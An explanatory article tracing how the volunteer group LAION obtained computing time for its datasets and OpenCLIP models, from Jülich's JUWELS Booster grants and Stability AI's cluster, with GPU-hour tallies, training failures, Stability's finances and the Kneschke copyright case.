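# Where LAION gets its computing power: Jülich supercomputers, Stability AI and public grants

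## 2021 to early 2022: how a volunteer group got onto a German supercomputer

LAION, short for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German non-profit that publishes free datasets and models for machine learning. Volunteers do most of its work. It is best known for LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion web images paired with captions, and for many of the OpenCLIP models, which match images with text. Those models were trained on computers belonging to the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, a public research facility in western Germany, the company Stability AI and, more recently, several European supercomputing centres.

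LAION formed on Discord, a chat platform. In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Christoph Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science at a German high school, feared that one to three companies would control the technology. He and other members of a Discord server for AI enthusiasts decided to build an open dataset, according to Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database*. Working unpaid, they collected 3 million image-text pairs within weeks and 400 million after three months. LAION's *Team* page lists four more founders (Jenia Jitsev, Richard Vencu, Romain Beaumont and Robert Kaczmarczyk) and names Theo Coombes, Mehdi Cherti and Aarush Katta as founding members. LAION is a registered association ("e.V."), the usual German legal form for clubs and small charities, and its *Privacy Policy*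 lists an address in Hamburg.

The first model LAION wanted to reproduce was CLIP, which OpenAI had also introduced in 2021. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers. Training makes the lists more similar when the text belongs to the image and less similar when it does not. The trained model can sort photographs into categories it was not trained on, search images by text, or guide an image generator. *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (Schuhmann, 2021) explained that OpenAI had released trained CLIP models but neither the training code nor the 400 million image-text pairs used to train them. Outsiders could therefore use CLIP but not repeat its training, study how the data had affected it, or build a larger version the same way.

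### Why volunteers could not train it themselves

Collecting the data suited volunteers because Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, gives its files away, and LAION split the work into small jobs that cheap rented servers could handle. In one setup, 100 single-core machines downloaded images while one RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, ran OpenAI's CLIP to check captions against pictures. This could add up to 25 million pairs a day, a rate at which 400 million would take 16 days.

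Training is harder to split up. OpenCLIP, the open-source training code, puts a copy of the model on every graphics processor (GPU) and gives each copy different image-text pairs. It then averages the resulting corrections from all the GPUs before any copy takes its next step. CLIP makes this harder because it learns by comparing every image in a batch with every caption, which produces N² similarity scores for a batch of N pairs. When N is 32,768, the full table takes about 4 GB of memory on each GPU. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses less memory, in which each GPU scores only its own n pairs against all N. This needs two n × N tables, which together take 64 MB when n is 256. But at every step, each GPU has to receive the features computed by all the others.

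LAION trained the first OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 model on LAION-400M, its first large dataset, using 400 NVIDIA A100 GPUs for about 127 hours. (ViT stands for vision transformer, the part of the model that reads the image. L means large, and 14 is the width in pixels of the patches into which the model cuts a picture. Smaller patches require more computing.) The training took about 50,800 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one GPU used for one hour. A single A100 would have needed about 5.8 years, and a gaming card longer.

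Even 400 volunteers with an A100 each could not have done this training run from home. It processed about 13 billion pairs, counting repeats, in batches of 38,400. That works out at roughly 340,000 steps, one every 1.35 seconds, and all 400 GPUs had to finish each step before the next could start. In a run like this, one frozen or slow GPU holds up all the rest. Beaumont ran into this often enough to write a tool for finding such GPUs (*Large Scale OpenCLIP*, 2022).

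LAION could not afford to rent GPUs either. Schuhmann later estimated that building the dataset had cost perhaps $10,000, which came from donors. Spread over 50,800 GPU-hours, that is about 20 cents an hour, far less than cloud companies charged for an A100. When LAION released the dataset in August 2021, Schuhmann asked readers to donate "either cash or computing time".

Run times are public for four models trained on LAION-400M. The last column shows how accurately each model labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard test, without being trained on the test's labels.

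| Model | A100 GPUs | Hours (approx.) | GPU-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 128 | 36 | 4,600 | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 176 | 61 | 10,700 | 67.1% |
| ViT-B/16+ | 224 | 61 | 13,620 | 69.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 | 127 | 50,800 | 72.8% |

Together they took just under 80,000 GPU-hours, or nine years on one GPU. The one that used the fewest GPU-hours scored within half a point of OpenAI's model of the same size, while the L/14 scored almost three points below its OpenAI counterpart.

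Ross Wightman, the engineer who ran the experiments, said in May 2022 that all the LAION-400M runs so far had taken place on a German supercomputer, under a research grant. The L/14 model was still training there. By then he had also trained one model on a larger dataset, using GPUs from Stability AI.

### The machine

That machine was JUWELS Booster, which Jülich brought into service in 2020. *JUWELS Booster* (Kesselheim, Herten and colleagues, 2021) describes 936 nodes, or servers, with four A100s each, for a total of 3,744 GPUs. The machine was then the fastest supercomputer in Europe and the seventh fastest in the world.

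For CLIP training, the network mattered as much as the GPUs. Each node has four 200-gigabit-per-second network adapters, one for each GPU. By comparison, the best of LAION's downloading machines had a one-gigabit connection. Jülich wired the nodes in groups of 48, with dense connections inside each group and ten links between each pair of groups. The L/14 run needed 100 nodes, more than a tenth of the machine, so it had to span at least three groups. The nodes have no disks, so they read data from a flash-based file system at up to 1,400 gigabytes per second, or from JUST, Jülich's main storage cluster, at up to 400.

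All this let a training job use more GPUs with little loss of efficiency. Cherti and colleagues timed a ViT-L/14 on up to 1,024 GPUs and found that efficiency stayed above about 84% of the ideal, in which doubling the GPUs halves the time. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) report in *LAION-5B* that they had to adapt OpenCLIP to run across JUWELS Booster before they could train anything on it.

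### How Jülich and its partners award time

Researchers compete for ordinary research allocations on JUWELS Booster, and nobody can buy one. An allocation is a fixed amount of computing time for a named project. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing (GCS), the association of Germany's three national supercomputing centres, funds this time and provides it at Jülich through the John von Neumann Institute for Computing (NIC). The Jülich Supercomputing Centre runs the machine and supports its users.

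GCS and Jülich invite proposals twice a year, in winter and summer. The winter 2021 call ran from 18 January to 15 February, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *Calls for Computing Time Applications* (2021), and the call a year later ran on almost the same dates. A principal investigator, who is responsible for the project, submits the proposal and estimates how much computing time the project needs. The estimate can be in processor core-hours or in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Jülich converts one into the other using the hardware's theoretical top speed, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *Apply for computing time*.

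Who reviews a request depends on its size. GCS judges large-scale projects in a national competition. Each member centre processes smaller requests itself, according to Scientific Computing World's *Gauss Centre for Supercomputing calls for large-scale project proposals*. At Jülich, these are called GCS/NIC regular projects. In 2022 the GCS review board chose the large-scale winners at the end of April for a start in May, so applicants waited about two and a half months. The competing projects were mostly from other sciences. The first large-scale round open to JUWELS Booster, in 2020, led to 16 awards across the GCS machines in fields from fluid mechanics to particle physics, according to insideHPC's *Projects Picked for Gauss Centre's Hawk and JUWELS HPC Systems* (2020).

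Allocations also expire, so a group that wants to continue training has to go back to the reviewers. LRZ's *Application for a project on SuperMUC-NG*, the guide for the GCS machine near Munich, allows large-scale projects 12 months to use their computing time and regular projects up to two years. Jülich likewise measures large-scale requests in operations per year.

The threshold for a large-scale project on JUWELS was 45 × 10²¹ floating-point operations a year, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *New GCS Large-Scale Projects Started in May 2021* (2021). An A100 at its peak rate of 19.5 trillion operations per second performs about 7 × 10¹⁶ in an hour, so the threshold was about 640,000 GPU-hours. The four LAION-400M runs used an eighth of that and could have fit comfortably within a regular project, unless failed runs and side experiments multiplied the total several times over.

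### Whether LAION could have applied itself

LAION almost certainly could not have applied for computing time on its own. According to HPCwire's *Jülich Supercomputing Centre Announces Calls for Computing Time Applications*, GCS opened both large-scale and regular projects to researchers at German universities and publicly funded research institutions. Jülich repeated that condition for regular projects in the winter calls of 2021 and 2022. LAION is a private association that was relying on small donations. Jülich's present overview uses the slightly looser phrase "German universities or research facilities", which might be stretched to include LAION, but the calls open at the time were stricter.

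The condition applies only to the principal investigator, though. Wightman could run jobs at Jülich without being on its staff, as long as someone eligible had won the computing time.

Two of LAION's founders, Jenia Jitsev and Mehdi Cherti, work at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Jitsev joined its parent institution, Forschungszentrum Jülich, in 2013 and moved to the supercomputing centre in 2017. He heads a lab there for large-scale machine learning and is also LAION's scientific director, according to *Jenia Jitsev*, a profile by Helmholtz, the research association to which Jülich belongs. Cherti is a researcher in the same lab. Beaumont, writing for LAION, thanks Jitsev for "supervision and coordination of the compute grants at JUWELS Booster". Cherti said in an interview, Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!*, that the two used their expertise "to get the LAION community experts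 onto the supercomputers at Jülich".

Jitsev recalled in the same interview that DALL-E had made him and Cherti want an open model for science, and that they came across Schuhmann and the others online while looking for people with the same goal. Their own research was already heading that way. In the workshop abstract *Impact of large-scale pre-training on intra- and inter-domain transfer learning*, Jitsev called for systematic experiments on how performance changes with model size, data and computing, and noted that they would need "vast compute resources". Kesselheim and colleagues, including Jitsev and Cherti, report training an image model for about 81 hours on 256 of the Booster's GPUs. That is some 20,700 GPU-hours, more than any of the LAION-400M runs except the L/14. The lab lacked an open dataset of hundreds of millions of captioned images, which LAION was building.

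Both sides gained, but LAION depended more on the arrangement, since the Jülich researchers could have applied for computing time without LAION. Under the published rules, LAION needed an eligible scientist to apply on its behalf and reviewers who kept finding that scientist's proposals worthwhile.

### Who paid for what

The computing time and the salaries came from different sources. Cherti and colleagues thank GCS for computing time on JUWELS Booster, provided through NIC, and Jülich for storage. They credit the Federal Ministry of Education and Research with part-funding Cherti and Jitsev through WestAI, a publicly funded AI service centre. Nothing in the acknowledgements suggests that the WestAI grant also bought GPU-hours for these models. Its number, 01IS22094B, suggests that it was awarded in 2022, probably too late to have paid for much work on the LAION-400M runs. Cherti and colleagues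 also thank Jülich's system administrators, one of them by name, for "endurance and patience" during long sessions. LAION would have had to find that kind of help itself if it had rented hardware.

Jülich staff also have an in-house route to computing time, which they share with RWTH Aachen University. The thanks to GCS and NIC suggest that the computing time for LAION's models came through the national route. Neither LAION nor Jülich appears to have published the size of the early allocations or the name of the project that held them. Beaumont mentions "compute grants" but gives no figures, and the acknowledgements in the scientific papers list only the funder and the machine.

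The 80,000 GPU-hours of the four finished runs are therefore a minimum. They exclude tests, crashes and repeated runs. During the B/16 run, the team found a bug that had kept the data from being shuffled properly, and fixed it only at the 26th of 32 passes through the dataset. Cherti gave a much larger figure in 2023, saying that training even a comparatively small model of this kind quickly takes 300,000 GPU-hours or more, which is 34 years on a single GPU.

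## 2022: which OpenCLIP models were trained on which machine

In 2022 the group moved on to LAION-2B, the 2.3 billion image-text pairs in LAION-5B that have English captions. On 15 September Beaumont announced three large CLIP models that the group had trained on it. Ross Wightman trained the smallest, ViT-L/14, on JUWELS Booster. Beaumont trained the other two, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, on the Stability cluster, which consisted of A100s that Stability AI rented from Amazon Web Services and shared with outside researchers. L/14 has 428 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), H/14 has 986 million and g/14 has 1.37 billion.

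In December Cherti and colleagues listed the GPU-hours and electricity used by 29 of the group's training runs, which totalled 1,058,318 GPU-hours and 370 megawatt-hours. Every run works out at about 350 watts per GPU, so they evidently calculated the electricity from the GPU-hours instead of metering it.

They did not list a machine for each run. For five of the runs on LAION-2B, the machine appears in the model cards, the descriptions that LAION publishes alongside its models. *Model Card for CLIP ViT-L/14* and *Model Card for CLIP ViT-B/16* list JUWELS Booster. *Model Card for CLIP ViT-H/14*, *Model Card for CLIP ViT-g/14* and *Model Card for CLIP ViT-B/32* list the Stability cluster.

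| Model | Samples seen | A100 GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | ImageNet accuracy | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 34 billion | 824 | 51 | 42,307 | 66.6% | Stability cluster |
| ViT-B/16 | 34 billion | 344 | 121 | 41,726 | 70.2% | JUWELS Booster |
| ViT-L/14 | 34 billion | 384 | 319 | 122,509 | 75.3% | JUWELS Booster |
| ViT-H/14 | 34 billion | 824 | 279 | 229,665 | 78.0% | Stability cluster |
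| ViT-g/14 | 13 billion | 800 | 137 | 109,392 | 76.7% | Stability cluster |

"Samples seen" is the number of image-text pairs a model processes in training, counting repeats. Cherti and colleagues rounded this number to a few standard values. The L/14 actually saw 32 billion samples and the g/14 about 12 billion.

### Dividing up a million GPU-hours

H/14 and g/14 account for 32% of the total. Adding the B/32 brings the Stability cluster to 381,364 GPU-hours, or 36%. This is a minimum, because some runs without a named machine may also have taken place there.

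The two Jülich runs in the table total 164,235 GPU-hours. Another of the 29 runs, a B/16 trained on LAION-400M, has the same GPU count, duration and batch size as the B/16 that Wightman trained at Jülich. If that run is included, the documented Jülich share is about 17%.

The other 23 runs, which used 47% of the GPU-hours, have no documented machine. Cherti and colleagues write that they trained on JUWELS Booster "and partly also" on Stability's machine, which suggests that most of the remainder ran at Jülich. Cherti, Beaumont, Wightman and Jitsev all ran experiments on both machines, so knowing who ran a model doesn't identify where it was trained. Cherti and colleagues also thank a third provider, the Helmholtz Data Federation, for computing resources, but don't say what ran there.

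If all the work outside the three Stability runs was done at Jülich, it used 676,954 GPU-hours. That is about 2% of the roughly 32.8 million GPU-hours JUWELS Booster can supply in a year. It was still a lot for one project, slightly more than the yearly threshold for the national large-scale competition.

The second machine let LAION train H/14 without tying up a large share of JUWELS Booster. The run used 824 GPUs for almost 12 days. That would have been 22% of JUWELS Booster's GPUs, and physicists and climate scientists would have had to wait for them. Renting was even further out of LAION's reach than it had been for the earlier models, because H/14 would have cost about $230,000 for every dollar charged per GPU-hour.

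### Two accounts of where H/14 and g/14 ran

The project's own documentation contradicts this division. A copy of the OpenCLIP README, the introductory page of the code repository, lists JUWELS Booster as the training machine for both H/14 and g/14. The mistake, if it is one, did not originate in the copy, because the main project's README contained the same sentences about both models. Ilharco Magalhães (2023), in *Add table with results in README and overall clarify it*, moved them to a separate file with the other model descriptions.

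If the account that places the training of H/14 and g/14 at Jülich is right, Jülich's documented share rises from 17% to 49% and Stability's falls from 36% to 4%.

The README is almost certainly wrong about H/14 and g/14. Beaumont, who ran both training jobs, wrote in the September post that they ran on the Stability cluster, and he thanked Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, for the GPUs for both models. He thanked the Gauss Centre only for the L/14. The model cards for H/14 and g/14 match Beaumont's account, and the README links to those cards in the same sentences that contradict them.

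The L/14 card is the most convincing evidence because it mentions the machine only in passing. It describes how Wightman's run at Jülich broke down, and adds that Beaumont, who was training H/14 and g/14 on the Stability cluster at the time, had hit similar trouble. These sources all come from one small group, so they are not independent. But they include first-hand accounts, whereas the README has only two sentences, which repeat the wording of the L/14 entry just above them. Someone probably copied that entry and changed the name and the score.

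The slip affects who gets credit. OpenCLIP's README acknowledges the Gauss Centre and Jülich but not Stability AI, although other entries in the documentation mention the company. Someone who relied on the README would conclude that German public funds had paid for H/14.

### The failure halfway through

All three large models became unstable about halfway through training. Wightman's L/14 reached epoch 75 of 160, with 200 million samples per epoch. Then its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rose sharply and the calculations began to return invalid numbers. Beaumont describes the loss climbing to about 11 and staying there. Matching captions to images at random in a batch of N pairs gives a loss of ln N, which is 11.3 for H/14's batches of 79,000 pairs, so a model with a loss of 11 was doing little better than guessing.

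Wightman and Beaumont together tried shuffling the data differently, changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model), capping the largest adjustments and altering the architecture. Most restarts failed within the same epoch as before. One altered architecture lasted until epoch 90 and then got stuck too. The L/14 run used about 766 GPU-hours per epoch on average, so that attempt probably used at least 11,000 GPU-hours, more than the entire B/16 run on LAION-400M.

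The fault was in float16, the number format the team had used for much of the arithmetic to save time and memory. It stores each number in 16 bits and cannot represent anything above 65,504. Bfloat16 also takes 16 bits but uses eight of them for the exponent instead of five, so it covers a far wider range of sizes but has fewer significant digits. Cherti and colleagues suspect that larger models produce larger internal values, which float16 handles badly.

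Boris Dayma and Mitchell Wortsman had each suggested trying float32, a 32-bit format, and doing so exposed the problem. Wightman restarted the L/14 from epoch 69 in float32, which was about 10% slower, and finished the run. Beaumont switched to bfloat16, after which H/14 processed 42 samples per second on each GPU, up from 30. Having two machines probably also helped with the diagnosis, because broken GPUs are unlikely to cause the same failure on unrelated hardware in two places.

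The published GPU-hours leave out much of the computing time used. For the three Stability runs, they match the number of samples divided by the speeds in Beaumont's post. H/14 made 16 passes through LAION-2B, or 34.725 billion samples. At 42 samples per second per GPU, that takes 229,665 GPU-hours, exactly the figure that Cherti and colleagues give. But H/14 ran at 30 samples per second per GPU until Beaumont changed the format. If the change came halfway through, the true figure is closer to 276,000 GPU-hours.

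The gap for g/14 is wider. Based on the batch sizes and speeds in the post, it saw about 8 billion samples at 20 per second per GPU and 4 billion at 31, which takes about 147,000 GPU-hours. The published figure is 109,392. With both corrections, the three Stability runs total about 465,000 GPU-hours, not counting failed attempts. Failed attempts at Jülich would add to its GPU-hours too, so the corrected figures don't give a reliable new percentage. The corrections do mean that the total of 1,058,318 is too low.

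Some runs are missing from the list, including Wightman's first model on LAION-2B, a B/32 trained on 112 of Stability's GPUs in spring 2022. Wightman reported 14 hours per pass, so the model's 16 passes took about 25,000 GPU-hours. Cherti and colleagues also mention experiments on up to 1,520 GPUs, but the largest run they list used 1,024.

### What the group could not afford to measure

Cherti and colleagues studied how accuracy grows with model size, dataset size and length of training. They trained the three smaller models, B/32, B/16 and L/14, on every combination of dataset size (80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs) and training length (3, 13 and 34 billion samples), for 27 runs in total. They trained H/14 and g/14 only once each, citing "compute constraints".

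A rough calculation supports this. If compute rises in proportion to samples seen, all nine combinations would have taken about 1 million GPU-hours for H/14, roughly as much as the whole study, and about 1.3 million for g/14. The group also could not fully tune the training settings for the large models, so it relied on small checks and on settings from earlier work.

The researchers fitted a power law to the runs they had, E = βC^α, where E is the error rate, C is the total computing used in training, and α and β are constants. On ImageNet they found α = −0.11 for OpenCLIP, so ten times more computing multiplies the error by 10^−0.11, or 0.78, a cut of about 22%. OpenAI's models had α = −0.16, a cut of about 31%. The researchers attribute the difference to the training data, which seems plausible, but they had only three comparable OpenAI models to fit. The upper end of the OpenCLIP curve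 also depends on only two models, H/14 and g/14, which differ in both size and length of training.

Because of the crashes, Beaumont chose a shorter schedule for g/14 to look for a fix with less compute. A full-length run at the final speed would have taken about 311,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times the published figure. On the shorter schedule, g/14, the largest model in the release, reached 76.7% on ImageNet and scored below the smaller H/14. H/14 had seen almost three times as many samples, so comparing the two does not show whether g/14's extra parameters were worthwhile.

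The power law predicted 79.1% for a g/14 trained on 34 billion samples. Jitsev later trained one on JUWELS Booster and the Stability cluster, using 1,480 GPUs. LAION's model card gives its score as 78.4%. The prediction was reasonably accurate for an extrapolation, but the 0.7-point shortfall cut the model's lead over H/14 from an expected 1.1 points to 0.4. Two B/32 runs with identical settings had also differed by 0.4 points, so that lead could be mostly chance.

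For the models the group had enough compute to train longer, the larger dataset gave better results only in the longer runs. After 13 billion samples, the B/32 scored 63.2% when trained on LAION-400M and 62.5% when trained on LAION-2B, which is more than five times larger. After 34 billion samples, the scores were 64.1% and 66.5%. The model gained little from more training on LAION-400M but kept improving on LAION-2B. The 66.5% model was trained on 824 Stability GPUs, so one of the paper's main findings about data came partly from the company's hardware. The L/14 runs show the same pattern, with the two datasets level after 13 billion samples and LAION-2B 1.3 points ahead after 34 billion.

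### Where H/14 stood in 2022

According to Beaumont, H/14 was the best open-source CLIP model in September 2022. OpenAI's L/14, the standard since 2021, scored 75.5% on ImageNet. LAION's own L/14 had nearly matched that score, and H/14 beat it by 2.5 points. H/14's lead was much larger in image retrieval, where a model has to find the picture that belongs to a caption. On the MS-COCO test, the right picture was among H/14's first five results 73.4% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's L/14.

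Google's private models BASIC and CoCa were still well ahead on ImageNet, at about 86%. They were trained on more data, including a private collection of labelled images whose categories overlap heavily with ImageNet's, so the comparison somewhat overstates their advantage. The gap in retrieval was small, with CoCa at 74.2% on MS-COCO. H/14 beat ALIGN, an earlier private Google model, on both tests.

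H/14 stood out because anyone could download it, along with the training code and the list of images. It led the open models for about four months. In January 2023 the group released ViT-G/14 (with a capital G), which has 2.54 billion parameters and reached 80.1%. LAION's *Reaching 80% zero-shot accuracy with OpenCLIP* acknowledges that Stability AI again provided the computers. Later that year an L/14 trained on 13 billion samples from DataComp-1B, a dataset whose makers had compared many ways of filtering web images, also overtook H/14, scoring 79.2%. An L/14 run of that length on LAION-2B had taken about 54,000 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of the published figure for H/14.

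## 2022 to 2024: what Stability AI gave, what it gained and how the support ended

Stability AI, the British start-up that supplied the GPUs for H/14 and g/14, was about as young as LAION. Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded it to build open-source AI models and adapt them for paying customers. In *Emad Mostaque*, a November 2022 Weights & Biases podcast interview, he said the company had only properly started a year earlier and had begun by supporting volunteer communities, including LAION.

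LAION filtered the data for LAION-5B between September 2021 and January 2022. The datasheet that Schuhmann and colleagues published with the dataset lists two sponsors, Stability AI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It gives no amounts. The sponsorship was probably modest, because the filtering ran on hundreds of small servers without GPUs and only a few servers with GPUs, and the contributors worked for free. Hugging Face also agreed to host the finished dataset's metadata.

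The GPU time was worth far more. Mostaque said the cluster had 4,000 A100s and was growing. JUWELS Booster had slightly fewer. That November, Stability chose Amazon Web Services (AWS), which was already renting it the GPUs, as its preferred cloud provider, according to Amazon's *Stability AI Selects AWS as Its Preferred Cloud Provider* (2022). LAION was therefore using machines that Stability itself rented and could keep only while it paid Amazon.

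LAION's three listed runs on the cluster used roughly 465,000 GPU-hours, which the whole cluster could supply in less than five days. Stability forecast that it would spend $99 million on compute in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Stability AI defaulted on payments to AWS, owed Google Cloud and CoreWeave*. If all that money had gone on 4,000 GPUs, each GPU-hour would have cost $2.83 and the three runs $1.3 million. This is a rough ceiling, and the real figure was probably lower, since the cluster had grown by then and Stability was also using other cloud companies. But even half as much would be 65 times the roughly $10,000 that donors had given LAION to build its first large dataset.

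### How outsiders got time on the cluster

Stability gave out compute without calls and review boards like the Gauss Centre's. Mostaque told the interviewer that active members of a community Stability supported, such as LAION for images or EleutherAI for language models, were most likely to get compute. He said they could get from one to 500 A100s, "depending on how good your thing is". Stability encouraged recipients to publish what they made but did not require it. Mostaque said the company was setting up a portal for grant applications and an independent board, which suggests that neither was working yet.

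H/14 and g/14 were each trained on far more GPUs than the upper figure he gave, so LAION evidently got better terms than an ordinary applicant. H/14 alone used about a fifth of the original cluster.

It is less clear who made these decisions. Mostaque may well have approved the large runs himself, though he did not say so. Beaumont thanked him personally for the GPUs, and Mostaque spoke of himself as "funding the entire open source art space" and called the allocation of resources "quite a centralized thing". At least one smaller grant came through the company's chief technology officer.

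The claimant in a copyright case against LAION said that one of its co-founders was "Head of Machine Learning Operations" at an AI company and that another member was a research scientist there (LG Hamburg, 2024). The regional court's published judgment blacks out the names, but the co-founder is almost certainly Richard Vencu, LAION's engineering lead, and the company Stability AI. Someone in that job would normally help run the company's training machines, which must have made it easier for LAION to use them. It is not public whether Vencu had any say in how much computing time LAION received.

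Stability's main attraction was speed. Mostaque said applications to public supercomputers took 6 to 12 months, though he called JUWELS "pretty good". Jülich was faster than that for people who applied just before a deadline, but those who had just missed one could easily wait more than half a year.

LAION arranged help for another volunteer project much more quickly. Stable Horde lets people with spare graphics cards generate images for people without them. It had begun asking its users to rate images for LAION, and they rated almost 130,000 in the first week. LAION then spoke to Stability, whose chief technology officer provided four virtual machines, each with an RTX 4000 graphics card, according to dbzer0's *Stable Horde receives stability.ai processing power!*, the project's own account. Stable Horde's developer had not taken part in the talks and had to set up the machines himself.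 Four cards with 8 GB of memory each are very little compared with what H/14 had used, but LAION could get Stability's hardware for a third party by asking, about a week after the ratings had started coming in.

### What Stability got in return

dbzer0 was open about the exchange: the ratings went to LAION "and by extension stability.ai". LAION used such ratings to train a model that predicts how attractive people will find a picture, and then used that model to pick out the better-looking images in its datasets. One of the resulting collections, LAION-Aesthetics v2, had relied on fewer than 600,000 ratings and was, in dbzer0's words, "instrumental" in training the first version of Stable Diffusion. A week of volunteers' clicks on Stable Horde had produced more than a fifth as many.

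Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could download and run at home, made Stability famous in August 2022. Stability had supplied the computing power for training, and the pictures and captions came from LAION's datasets. The generator's two lead developers came from a university research group in Germany; by November one worked for Stability and the other for Runway, another start-up. That autumn, Stability raised $101 million from investors at a valuation of $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*.

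It is impossible to say how much of that valuation Stability owed to LAION. Any competitor could download the same data for free, and some did. Stability gained because the data existed in time for a summer 2022 release.

Stability benefited more directly from the GPU time it lent LAION to train H/14. An image generator needs a text encoder, which turns the user's prompt into numbers that steer the picture. The first Stable Diffusion used the text half of OpenAI's CLIP. Version 2, which Stability released in November 2022, two months after H/14 came out, used the text half of H/14 instead. The company therefore no longer relied on a component whose training data OpenAI had never published. H/14 had a clear commercial use, whereas Mostaque told his interviewer that some projects Stability funded, such as a biology community, had "no business logic" at the moment.

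### The charge of commercial control

In September 2022 the technology writer Andy Baio called arrangements like this one "data laundering". He argued that companies pay universities and non-profits to collect data and train models, then use the results commercially while the research label protects them from accountability. Scraping for which a company might be sued looks more defensible when a non-profit does it.

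LAION faced a similar charge in court when Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued it for downloading one of his pictures in 2021 while checking captions for LAION-5B. Section 60d of the German Copyright Act allows research organisations to copy works for text and data mining, which means analysing them automatically to extract information. An organisation loses that right if it works with a private company that has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Kneschke argued that this exclusion applied to LAION, according to IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024).

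He offered three pieces of evidence. A company's founder had said in an interview that the company financed the dataset. Two LAION members worked for that company. In a September 2021 chat, a LAION co-founder had urged colleagues to hurry because a different company, or one of its employees, had given $5,000. The co-founder had also suggested giving that company the data even if the public could not have it yet.

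LAION replied that the first company had provided computing resources "in the founding phase", as had another body, probably Jülich, whose name is also blacked out. It said it had received no money from the company, had not otherwise worked with it and gave it no preferential access. It added that neither the company nor any of its legal representatives belonged to LAION, and that members with jobs at technology firms worked for LAION unpaid and needed to earn a living elsewhere.

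In September 2024 the court dismissed the suit. It found that two employees did not give their employer decisive influence over LAION, and that Kneschke had not alleged that the employer saw the data before anyone else. The court left open whether the chat showed a real offer of early access, because nothing suggested that the company connected with the $5,000 had any control over LAION. It also held that whether research is non-commercial depends on the work itself, regardless of how the institution is organised or funded. LAION met this test by giving the dataset away.

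If the company is Stability, parts of LAION's account are hard to reconcile with the public record. H/14 and ViT-G/14, which LAION trained on Stability's computers, came out 14 and 18 months after LAION's founding meeting on 7 July 2021, which seems late for a founding phase. The Stable Horde deal also looks like another kind of cooperation. The statement about money is easier to accept, since a sponsor can give computing time instead of money and the datasheet does not mention cash.

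None of this would necessarily have changed the result. Kneschke had to prove both influence and preferential access. A company that lends a fifth of its cluster to a group with no money could plausibly influence it, if only because the group would want to borrow GPUs again. Preferential access is much harder to show when the group publishes its datasets and models for everyone. The case also concerned a download in 2021, before any of the large training runs on Stability's cluster. The judgment settles less about Baio's complaint than it might seem to, because he objected to companies benefiting from research they had paid for, which German law allows as long as they do not both control the research and get the results first.

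Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. The appeal court found that no private company had a decisive influence on LAION, according to the court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). The law firm Freshfields reports that the court saw no evidence of privileged access either. The court also accepted a second defence, under Section 44b, which the lower court had left undecided. This section lets anyone, companies included, copy works for data mining unless the owner has forbidden it in machine-readable form, so LAION's links with Stability are irrelevant to this defence. Kneschke's picture agency had banned bots in an ordinary English sentence on its website, and he had not shown that software could have understood such a sentence in 2021, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

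This latest ruling is not final. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge said that it would have to ask the EU's Court of Justice about any unresolved points of European law, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the court as poised to do so. The Federal Court will announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If it refers the case to the EU court, the question of commercial influence could stay open much longer.

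### The money runs out

Stability had nearly collapsed by the time a judge considered whether it had controlled LAION, and computing was its largest expense. Bergen and Metz (2023) reported that November, in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers*, that the company was spending about $8 million a month and had taken in $1.2 million in August. Investors were pressing Mostaque to resign, and the company had explored a sale.

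Forbes later obtained internal documents in which Stability projected $11 million in revenue and $153 million in costs for 2023, according to *Instability at Stability AI*, a summary of the Forbes investigation. Compute made up $99 million of the costs, nine times the revenue, and most of the other $54 million was for staff. Total costs came to almost $13 million a month, well above Bergen and Metz's figure, though the two reports may not be counting the same things. At either rate, the $101 million raised in 2022 could not have lasted long. At one point Stability had less than $4 million in cash, although Intel put in $20 million.

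Stability AI coped partly by leaving Amazon Web Services (AWS) bills unpaid. According to Data Center Dynamics, an internal forecast from October 2023 shows that the company underpaid its July AWS bill by $1 million and planned to pay none of the $7 million due for August. The August bill was nearly six times that month's revenue. The September and October bills were also outstanding, and Stability owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, another cloud company.

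LAION's training runs cannot have contributed much to this. At the maximum price calculated above, all three runs of 2022 would have cost little more than 1% of the compute budget for 2023. The trouble came from renting a cluster of thousands of GPUs, which Stability AI had to pay for every month whether or not the models trained on it earned anything. Mostaque had seemed aware that this could not last in that form. In the 2022 interview he said that a cluster of this size "should be a public good eventually" and mentioned a proposal for a national research cloud in the United States.

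Mostaque resigned in March 2024, and two interim chief executives took over. Metz and Bergen (2024) describe an exodus of staff in *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) report in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder* that his relations with two large investors, Coatue and Lightspeed, had soured within months of their backing him.

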